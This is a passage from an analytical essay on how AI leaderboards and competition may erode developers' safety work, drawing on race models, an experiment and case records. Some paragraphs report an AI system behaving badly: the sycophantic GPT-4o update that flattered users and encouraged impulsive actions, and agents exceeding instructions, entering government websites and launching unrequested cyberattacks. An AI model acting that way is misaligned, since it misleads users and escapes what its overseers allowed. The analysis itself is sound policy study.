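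An employer can respond by weakening the reward for the task it can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage is sometimes best, even when some tasks can be measured well. Suppose a unit of ranked work is worth 1 to society, and a unit of safety work is worth 0.5 more to society than to the developer. If the developer doesn't mind risk, the best value of a, the reward for ranked work, is 1 − 0.5k, which is 0.75 when k is 0.5 and 1.25 when k is −0.5. But no one sets this reward for the AI industry. It results from the separate decisions of investors, customers and journalists, who have little reason to consider how those decisions affect safety work.

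Another remedy is to give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. A developer does this when it sets up a separate safety team, which stops individual researchers from dropping safety work to improve a score. The separation doesn't help much if both teams need the same chips or if management won't postpone a launch. Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that an employer can restrict the competing activity instead of rewarding the neglected one. For a developer, that could mean a minimum testing period before any release.

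Leaderboard operators control the weight of each test in the overall score. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, apply the multitask model to this choice. In their simplest case, the best weight for a test is

$$v = \frac{xw}{x + rs}$$

Here w is the social value of doing better on the test, x is how easily a developer can improve, s is the random noise in the score, and r is the developer's dislike of risk. When x is 1, the test's weight is w if rs is 0 and half of w if rs is 1. The weight is lower in the second case because a cautious developer needs a higher expected return to invest in a result that depends partly on chance.

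This implies that if safety tests are noisier than exam questions, even a well-meaning operator would give them less weight than their importance suggests. Haupt and colleagues did not examine that case. They based social value on what workers want AI to do, which they acknowledge leaves out safety risks to other people.

### Whether safety and capability work compete

Several things can make k positive. Safety work uses skilled researchers and chips that could otherwise help build the next model. Launch dates may matter most. An extra month of testing gives rivals time to release something better, so a model that would have ranked first may come out in third place.

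But some safety work also improves the product. Businesses want models that follow instructions, admit uncertainty and don't delete files by mistake. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, grew out of alignment research and became a standard way to make chatbots useful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that competition need not reduce safety, because liability and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome.

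The value of k therefore probably differs between kinds of safety work. Making a coding agent more reliable helps sell it. Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon takes time and scarce experts, and most customers would never notice whether it had been done. Refusing dangerous requests can even reduce a model's votes on a leaderboard like Arena. Pressure from rankings could therefore increase a developer's total safety effort while shifting it away from rare but catastrophic risks.

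The effect on safety also depends on how developers try to raise their rank. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) distinguishes investing in genuine quality from optimising for a particular benchmark. Improving a model's judgement may also make it safer, but tuning it to produce longer answers with more emoji, as in Meta's experimental version of Llama 4, takes effort without that benefit.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many harms from AI fall on people other than the developer or its customers, which gives companies less reason to prevent them. This lowers b, and a developer with a low b would do little safety work even without leaderboards. The ranking reduces that work further only if k is positive.

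A high rank could attract money for more staff and chips, easing the conflict between speed and safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines firms that divide limited resources between the two. Giving each firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on the size of the market. Dividing the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed. A leaderboard that helped unknown developers attract funding could therefore make the race more dangerous, even as it made competition fairer.

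There is some evidence that developers work hardest on the ranked abilities in which they lag. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) tracked Arena scores in eight categories, such as coding, mathematics and creative writing, from March 2024 to September 2026. For every extra 10 points a developer trailed its best rival in a category, its next releases improved by an additional 4.8 points in that category. Larger gaps were followed by larger gains for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to study.

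Part of this could be luck, since a higher score tends to follow an unluckily low one, but Raman and colleagues found that noise alone did not explain the pattern. They also say their results don't show that the leaderboard caused it. A developer whose model is bad at coding will hear about it from customers even without a leaderboard. All eight categories are abilities that Arena's users vote on, so the data cannot show whether the extra effort reduced safety work.

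A better test would track a developer's safety staff, computing power and testing time when rank suddenly becomes more valuable, for instance because a large customer starts choosing models by rank. If the developer worked harder to raise its rank on a fixed budget without cutting any of these, that would be evidence against a positive *k*. The multitask argument also requires rank itself to attract money, because otherwise *a* stays the same, and there is little evidence that it does attract money.

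### A race in which knowledge raises the risk

A ranking could also affect safety by showing developers how close their rivals are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team draws a random capability c between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins.

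The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A team can gain at most one point by abandoning safety, so the higher µ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting safety.

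The danger depends on what the teams know when they choose their safety levels. One example is a race between two teams with e = 1 and µ = 3.

*Neither team knows any capabilities, even its own.* Suppose both choose complete safety, so each has an even chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/3. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it now causes a disaster with probability ε, for an expected loss of ε/2. This loss is larger than the gain, so both teams stay at complete safety and the risk of disaster is zero.

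When each team knows only its own capability, a weak team needs to take risks to have much chance of winning. In equilibrium, where neither team can gain by changing its choice alone, a team with capability x below 2 chooses a safety level of x/2, and a stronger team chooses complete safety. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the risk of disaster is 4/27, or about 15%.

*Both teams know both capabilities.* At e = 1, the team behind drops all precautions because it considers its rival's success no better than a disaster. The leader can then stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead, so a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.2. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe. The average risk is 8/27, or about 30%.

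Two pairs of teams show why knowing the rival's capability can help or hurt:

| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 and 2.3 | 0% | 80% |
| 1.2 and 0.1 | 40% | 0% |
| Average over all pairs | 15% | 30% |

In the first pair, each team is strong enough to feel secure until it learns how close the other is. In the second, the leader is weak and takes risks until it learns that its rival is much weaker. The first situation matters more when µ is high. Two teams can be close at any level of capability, but when each knows only its own capability, there is danger only if both are weak.

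More information does not always increase the danger under Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, although their abstract concludes that it does. With e = 0.5 and µ = 1, the risk is about 56% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they also know each other's. The risk is still lowest when they know neither. Extra competitors usually increase it. With five teams instead of two in the original example, the risk without any information rises from zero to 40%.

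In the model, safety always slows a team down. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion tagged *ai arms race* objected that an AI must be safe in at least some respects to work in the real world. This objection, which is again the argument for a negative k, is persuasive for everyday reliability but less so for precautions against a disaster that a system would cause only after performing well for a long time.

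### Races in which knowledge helps

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model of two states, a state with a lead of g wins with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-mg)}$$

The decisiveness of the race, m, determines how much a lead improves the chance of winning. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 1, 77% when m is 6, and 98% when m is 20. If m is low, cutting corners does little to improve a side's chances, so both sides are more careful. In the main numerical example, letting each side know both capabilities, rather than only its own, makes the race riskier when m is above 6 and safer when m is below 6.

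Commercial competition between AI developers seems less decisive than the race to transformative AI that Armstrong and colleagues had in mind. Leads at the top of Arena are small, and customers spread their spending widely. Raman and colleagues find that the effective number of developers on OpenRouter, which gives more weight to developers with a larger share of usage, rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. If developers care mainly about sales, Emery-Xu and colleagues' result suggests that knowing their rivals' position could make them more careful.

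If developers believe that the first to build a much more powerful AI will win permanently, the opposite is likely. The field has also become more crowded. On Arena, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026, and the number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold.

False information can be dangerous too. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that he hoped to convince the United States that it could not catch up. But the US Air Force already believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues use this and other cases to illustrate their model, not to test it. Still, the missile case suggests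 that benchmark spin could do harm beyond its effects on customers and investors, because a developer that exaggerates its lead may frighten its rivals into cutting their safety work.

Being first isn't always an advantage. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may release AI too early to get ahead, but may also hold back to learn from a rival's experience. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind and not very capable avoids using a risky technology until it catches up with the leader.

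In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level only once. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that respond to each other over time. Each firm keeps developing more advanced technology until it decides to stop for good, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. If the firms see each other's decisions immediately, one can stop knowing that the other will notice and stop too. Neither then goes further than a firm would if its rival stood still. If they find out slowly, both may race until disaster is certain.

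When firms trust each other only moderately, better monitoring can keep them from stopping early. Each may wait for the other to stop first, because it loses less by waiting if it will hear about its rival's decision quickly. Very fast monitoring, however, makes an early stop possible again.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a later paper by the same economists, models firms that can slow down and speed up again. It assumes that safety research advances at a steady speed and that the danger grows as AI gets further ahead of it. At moderate levels of risk, two firms can both keep to the speed of safety research because each expects that if it speeds up, the other will start racing. But if firms keep new models secret until release, one can build up a lead before the other reacts. Restraint then lasts only if the delay between development and release is short enough.

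### What a leaderboard tells developers

The argument from *Racing to the Precipice* applies to leaderboards only if developers learn something new from them, early enough to affect their safety decisions. Large developers can usually test a rival's model on the day it comes out. They can also use private testing on Arena to compare their unreleased versions with rivals' models before anyone publishes a rank. Large developers therefore probably learn less from the public leaderboard than small developers do.

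Leaderboards also show mostly finished models. A developer deciding how long to test its next model wants to know what its rivals are about to release, and last month's ranking is a poor guide to that. For the same reason, a leaderboard does little to shorten the delay that undermines restraint in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. A ranking of abilities also doesn't directly show whether a rival has reduced its safety testing.

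A public ranking could still matter even if developers learn nothing from it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the incentive to race into three parts: impatience, a danger that firms share, and the contest for a prize. A leaderboard could most directly affect the contest, by making investors and customers care more about who comes first. That would mean a higher *a* in the multitask model, and a higher *e* in Armstrong and colleagues' model because losing to a rival would hurt more.

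These explanations predict different behaviour. If developers respond to the information in a table, they will shorten testing when it unexpectedly shows a rival close behind, and take more time when it shows a large lead. Evidence that testing times don't vary with the gap, or that developers had already predicted their rivals' scores accurately, would count against this explanation. If developers respond to the reward for rank, they will cut back on testing most where first place brings in the most money, even when the scores are no surprise.

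An experiment with 338 people gives a first idea of how people respond to their position in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. Unsafe choices also had a higher immediate payoff, but they increased the chance of a setback for anyone who won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

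The researchers had planned to test whether participants played more safely when the maximum risk was 90% rather than 60%, and whether attitudes to risk predicted their choices. They found support for neither idea. In a later, exploratory analysis, participants were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so, and this held in every version they ran.

The effect in the paper's title is weaker than the effect of seeing a rival take risks, but a leaderboard of abilities doesn't show whether rivals are taking risks. When both players in a pair had just played safely, being further behind was associated with more unsafe choices, but the result was barely significant in one version (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among participants who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimates suggest that being further behind was associated with slightly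 fewer unsafe choices.

Both players in every pair also knew where they stood, so the experiment cannot show what difference a visible ranking makes. Fernández Domingos and Han could find out by repeating it and hiding the positions from half of the pairs.

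## What the record shows about safety work under competition

No developer is known to have said publicly that it cut safety work because of a ranking. Several have said that competition limits how much they can slow down on their own, but OpenAI and Anthropic delayed new models for safety reasons in 2026 while competing closely with each other.

The strongest evidence for a ranking effect would be a document in which a developer gives a leaderboard as the reason for skipping or shortening safety work. A document that mentions competition but no ranking is weaker evidence, because developers would compete for customers even without rankings. A coincidence is weaker still, such as a developer announcing that it is first on Arena and publishing its safety report late.

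| Case | What happened to safety work | Reason on record | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy change, February 2026 | Anthropic dropped a promise to pause training on its own | Rivals would carry on | Competition named |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases, April 2025 | OpenAI may relax its safeguards in some circumstances | A rival's risky release | Competition named |
| OpenAI's shorter testing, April 2025 | Some testers had days instead of months | Insiders blamed competition; OpenAI cited efficiency | Competition named, but only by insiders |
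| OpenAI's "code red", December 2025 | No reported cut | Pressure from Google | Competition named, with no known effect on safety work |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Google published its safety report three weeks after release | The release was experimental | Coincidence |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | xAI published its safety report six weeks after release | No clear explanation | Coincidence |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI launched despite testers' doubts | Users liked the new version | Coincidence |

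The empty top grade is at most weak evidence that rankings have no effect, because a developer that cut its testing to reach first place would have little reason to disclose it.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more dangerous. The first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026 and promised regular public reports on its models' risks instead. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead.

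According to *TIME*, Anthropic would still consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its promise therefore depends partly on its standing, and a lead gives it more reason to slow down. The same commitment would not apply to a developer that thinks it is behind.

Anthropic made a similar case to investors that autumn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale and concluded that the company would not slow down on its own. Anthropic also expected to lose to its rivals unless its models learned to improve their successors. Companies list many threats in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so such warnings are not always sincere forecasts, but this one is consistent with the policy change eight months earlier.

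Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of Anthropic's policy, has allowed OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm beforehand that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

The clause depends on how dangerous a rival's model is, whatever its rank, so even a first-place model could not trigger it if it were well protected. The clause only permits OpenAI to weaken its safeguards, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI has done so.

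Employees have described the same pressure. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 people working at leading AI companies wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI research. This is better evidence than a few anonymous complaints, but the signatories wrote about the speed of research in general and did not mention leaderboards.

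A company can also blame competition to excuse its own decisions, and a company that is ahead may welcome rules that slow everyone down equally. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made the argument. Karpf describes a contest for market share and investors' money, which a developer could want just as much without a public ranking.

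### Testing time, staff and computing power

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had begun giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models for dangerous abilities. Testers had six months with GPT-4, which came out in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI was under pressure to release models quickly and keep its competitive edge. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

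Automation is a good explanation for tests that a computer can run and mark, but a less convincing one for work in which experts have to explore what a model can do. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. However, the sources are anonymous and OpenAI's explanation does not mention competition, so this case is weaker evidence than the two written policies.

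In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new alignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team broke up within a year, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received anything close to that share. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, resigned and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. Leike's complaint was about products, which bring in revenue whether or not they rank highly, so it doesn't show that rankings drew resources away from safety work.

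Anthropic, by contrast, plans to reassign more than 100 additional engineers to safety, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026). That is a large number, but its significance depends on how many engineers work on making models more capable.

Developers don't regularly publish comparable figures for safety staff, spending or testing time, so researchers can't check whether these resources shrink when a developer falls in the rankings.

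### Late system cards

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and announced that the model had taken first place on LMArena. Google published the model card, its name for a system card, about three weeks later. It told the news site *TechCrunch* that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published a model card on 20 August. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the omission, although they worked for competitors. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but outsiders could not see the results at the time. That same month, Business Insider reported on xAI's attempt to climb LMArena's coding leaderboard.

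In both cases the developer cared about its rank and was late with its safety report. That is suggestive, but a late report does not prove that the developer skipped any tests. It is stronger evidence that the developer was unwilling to delay a launch until the report was ready.

Pressure to rank first doesn't alone explain which other releases that spring came with safety reports. OpenAI published a system card for o3 on the day of its release, though o3 was also competing for the top places. It published none for GPT-4.1, saying the model was not a frontier model, or one of the most advanced. If pressure to rank first were the main cause of missing reports, o3 should have been more likely than GPT-4.1 to lack one.

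### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI introduced a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, including whether they are correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Memory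 of earlier conversations may have worsened the problem in some cases.

OpenAI's automated tests of the new version looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery that could have confirmed this. It followed the users' response and launched, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

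The decision resembles the multitask problem, in which effort goes to whatever is easiest to measure, because OpenAI had a number for user approval but none for its testers' unease. Its tests for dangerous uses could block a launch, but it had mostly used its tests for deception and invented facts to track progress. OpenAI promised to let such behaviour block future launches, even if user tests looked good.

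In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither explanation mentions a rival or a leaderboard. This case is weak evidence about rankings because the approval came from users within ChatGPT, but it is strong evidence that approval ratings, whether from Arena's voters or a developer's own users, can outweigh expert judgement.

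### OpenAI's "code red"

On 1 December 2025, about two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), he called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and told staff to delay other projects. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini AI outpaces ChatGPT*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, lists the priorities as personalisation, speed, reliability and a wider range of topics.

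Several reports connect the memo with LMArena. Invezz (2025) called the timing "no coincidence" and noted that Gemini 3 had just topped the leaderboard with 1501 points, the first score above 1500. *OpenAI CEO declares "code red" as Gemini gains 200 million users* also mentions the leaderboard. In both, the journalists make the connection themselves, without quoting a line of the memo that does so. The full memo is not public, so Altman may well have mentioned rankings too.

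The memo would not show that safety work suffered even if it named Arena as a target. OpenAI put off work on advertising, AI agents for shopping and health, and Pulse, a personal assistant. Altman also set up daily calls for those improving ChatGPT and encouraged staff to change teams temporarily. The reports do not mention any safety researchers moving. The episode does show that a rival's success can make a developer reassign staff within weeks, which is a necessary step in the argument that competition draws developers away from safety work.

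OpenAI had other reasons to worry. eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’* reports that Gemini's monthly users rose from 450 million in July to 650 million in October, before Gemini 3 reached the top of Arena. Google's image generator, released in August, helped attract the new users. Anthropic was gaining business customers and programmers. Altman had conceded that Google's progress could create "temporary economic headwinds" for OpenAI, according to The Daily Upside.

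Goldman (2025) recalls that Google declared its own code red over ChatGPT three years earlier. That was in December 2022, before Chatbot Arena started in 2023. Google reassigned teams across the company to build competing products, much as OpenAI did later, but it was responding to ChatGPT's rapid growth rather than to a lost place on that leaderboard.

### The delays of 2026

OpenAI slowed its work on new models several times in 2026. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that in August the company said it was slowing the development and release of new models because of security and alignment concerns. In September it paused training of its most advanced models and then held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but OpenAI also had to prevent unauthorised behaviour, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said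 the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

OpenAI was under heavy outside pressure by then. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company had disclosed cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions, including by entering government websites without permission. OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra one day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. These events show that public incidents can outweigh the wish to release a model quickly, but they are weaker evidence of what OpenAI would have done without those incidents.

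Anthropic's delay is a better test because the company said no incident had prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation and described steps Anthropic was taking voluntarily. The company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

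Anthropic had high rankings to lose that autumn, when its models were first for creative writing on Arena and for coding agents on Artificial Analysis's index. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The effect on dangerous AI is probably much smaller. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days, based on a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic postponed one training run but did not stop its research, so it can use the six weeks to find better methods for that run and improve its existing models.

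Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable AI. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same forecasting model to estimate the effect of such waits on the arrival of superintelligence. The predicted effects are larger than those of the training delay because the wait applies again to every new model:

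| Measure | Milestone | Predicted delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait after each model | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait after each model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait after each model | Superintelligence | 37 days |

These are middle estimates from very uncertain forecasts, and they assume that developers keep to the waiting period throughout. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate and imagines six more generations of Claude before AI becomes extremely powerful. Six waits would total 84 days if all such research stopped each time. Gould and Bostock's figure is lower because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only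 slightly worse.

For rankings, a delay's commercial cost matters more than its effect on dangerous capabilities. A delay that hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives could still keep a developer out of first place for several weeks. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). That could affect its rank more directly, since Arena requires developers to release a model within two weeks of receiving its score. Anthropic therefore seems to have accepted some risk to its rank, which is evidence against the claim that competition for rank always outweighs safety.

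The delay may have hurt Anthropic's competitive position less than it seems. According to Deutscher, OpenAI said the same day that it had taken a similar step with its next flagship model. If two close rivals both lose six weeks, neither falls behind the other, although Google and the Chinese developers can catch up. Lotz also notes that Amodei's essay came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock-market debut. A developer gains most from a high rank before it sells shares, so a delay did less harm at the end of November than it would have done in the spring.

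Outsiders can't easily tell how long Anthropic would have waited anyway. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that the company might have finished pretraining some models and moved on to the later stages of training, as it would have done without a pause. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and could settle the question by publishing the original training schedule.

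Amodei argues that competition can also increase safety work. When new recruits have chosen Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterward. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that applicants may praise a practice mainly to fit in, which would mislead other companies about its importance. He also disputes how consistently Anthropic gives up money for safety, finding that it sometimes does and sometimes doesn't.

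### Other reasons to hurry

A leaderboard is only one of the pressures on a developer, and the others tend to change at the same time. A developer that shortens its testing after a rival's release may be reacting to lost customers rather than a lower rank. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's code red, because Gemini was gaining both users and rank in the same few months.

The effect of investor pressure is harder to separate from that of rankings. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand. A company with such commitments needs its revenue to grow quickly, with or without public rankings. But if investors value its shares partly on its Arena ranking, the leaderboard also influences the company through investor pressure. A study that controlled for that pressure would then remove part of the effect it was meant to find.

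Rivalry between countries is another motive. Amodei opposes a full pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he estimates that US models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. Public rankings can make a foreign rival's progress more visible, but governments would worry about it even without rankings. This motive should make a US developer respond more strongly to a Chinese model than to an American one of the same rank.

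Finally, a developer may believe that whoever gets far enough ahead will stay there. This belief became more plausible in 2026 as AI took over more of the work of building AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down, neither related to public rankings. One is the acceleration from AI building AI, and the other is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for.

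A race of this kind depends on the models that developers use in their own research, which Arena's public leaderboard leaves out. A developer could fall to fifth place on Arena while its internal models pulled ahead of its competitors', and it would probably base its safety decisions on what it knew about those internal models.

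## Where AI developers differ from campaigns

A developer can rebuild its product to suit a test much more easily than a candidate can change, so leaderboards are easier to game than polls. But customers can try the models themselves and still buy from the second-ranked developer, so a high rank matters less than it does in an election. The company behind the best-known leaderboard also sells services to the developers it ranks. Law schools are in some ways a closer comparison than campaigns, and sociologists have studied in detail how a national ranking changed them.

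### What the standings measure

AI developers have more room to game benchmarks than campaigns have to game polls. An election poll samples the people who will decide the result, so a candidate who rises in an accurate poll has usually gained real support. The election soon shows how accurate the poll was. Most benchmarks test the product rather than sample its customers. A better score on a mathematics exam helps a customer only if the model also does better on the customer's own work, and no later event like an election shows whether it does.

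Arena is itself a poll, and its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, compares it to a democracy. In *$100M in eight months*, he tells users that voting "allows us to represent people". But pollsters try to match their sample to the electorate, while Arena counts anyone who chooses to vote. LMArena considers this a strength because unpaid volunteers vote out of interest and ask their own questions. These volunteers may still differ from the people who pay for AI. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) describes the users of other voting platforms as mostly tech enthusiasts. Scale AI's rival leaderboard was meant to rank models separately by region, profession and age group.

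More votes don't solve this problem. Suppose model A wins 60% of votes against model B among programmers and 45% among everyone else. If programmers cast 60% of the votes on a leaderboard, A wins 54% overall and leads by 28 Arena points. If programmers are 20% of a developer's customers, A would win 48% of the votes among all its customers and trail by 14 points. Millions of votes would make the confidence interval tiny, but the leaderboard would still rank A above B when the developer's customers prefer B.

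A developer that tunes its model to Arena's voters may therefore rise in the rankings without gaining many customers. This strengthens the gaming link and weakens the money link, at least among buyers who know how the voters differ from them.

### A contest with no election day

A presidential election has a fixed date and one winner, and the runner-up gets almost nothing. A developer in second place can keep selling its model and may be first again in a few months. If it delays a launch to finish its safety tests, it loses some sales but can still compete. For an ordinary product, this difference weakens the argument that competition for rank forces developers to neglect safety.

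A delay matters more if developers expect the first company to reach some level of AI to stay ahead for good. To use invented figures, suppose first place brings in an extra $10 million a week, so a six-week delay costs at most $60 million. If a permanent lead is worth $100 billion, and the same delay reduces a developer's chance of winning it by one percentage point, the expected loss is $1 billion. Even a small drop in the chance of a permanent lead can therefore outweigh all the ordinary income lost during a delay.

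This belief strengthens the link between competition and neglected safety work, but it does not give public rankings a larger role in that neglect, because they leave out the internal models on which such a lead would depend.

The lack of an end date also has a disadvantage, because a developer never reaches a point when it can stop worrying about its standing and catch up on what it neglected. Developers also release their products during the contest, whereas a challenger for office usually campaigns first and governs later. If a developer skips a test to launch sooner, the resulting harm can begin on launch day.

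### Retraining the product and trying it out

A developer can adjust a model within weeks, or prepare several versions and decide later which one to release. A candidate can change a slogan overnight, but voters may remember an old position and distrust a new one. In 2025, LMArena told its users that their preferences had already changed how developers trained models and which ones they released. The ease of changing a model strengthens the link between rankings and gaming more than any other difference from campaigns.

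A good leaderboard can do more for the public than a good poll. If its voters resemble a developer's customers and its questions resemble theirs, training a model to rank higher will make it more useful to those customers, whereas publishing a campaign's most flattering poll does not make the candidate any more useful to voters.

Users can also check a model's ranking for themselves. Most models are cheap or free to try, whereas voters can't try out a president before the election. LMArena publishes scores only for publicly available models, so that people can compare the scores with their own experience. This weakens the links from rank to money and from rank to spin.

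However, trying a model is a poor way for customers to discover rare failures. If a coding agent deletes the wrong files once in every 1,000 tasks, a company that tries it on 200 tasks has an 82% chance of never seeing the problem (0.999<sup>200</sup> ≈ 0.82). If the company then uses the agent for 100,000 tasks, it should expect about 100 failures. Ordinary use would also never reveal whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. Customer trials therefore do much more to keep developers honest about everyday quality than about safety.

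### Who bears the harm

Voters have to live under the government they elect even if they ignore policy, but someone who buys an AI model without asking about its safety may never suffer for it, because an AI-assisted cyberattack can harm people who have never used the model. Even a fully informed customer may have little reason to pay more for safeguards that mainly protect strangers.

In the multitask model, harm to outsiders means a lower b, the developer's own benefit from safety effort. A low b also makes the remaining safety work more vulnerable to rankings. Suppose safety and ranked work compete, with k = 0.5, and a, the reward for ranked effort, rises from 1 to 1.5:

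| Developer's own benefit from safety effort (b) | Safety effort before | Safety effort after | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | One half |
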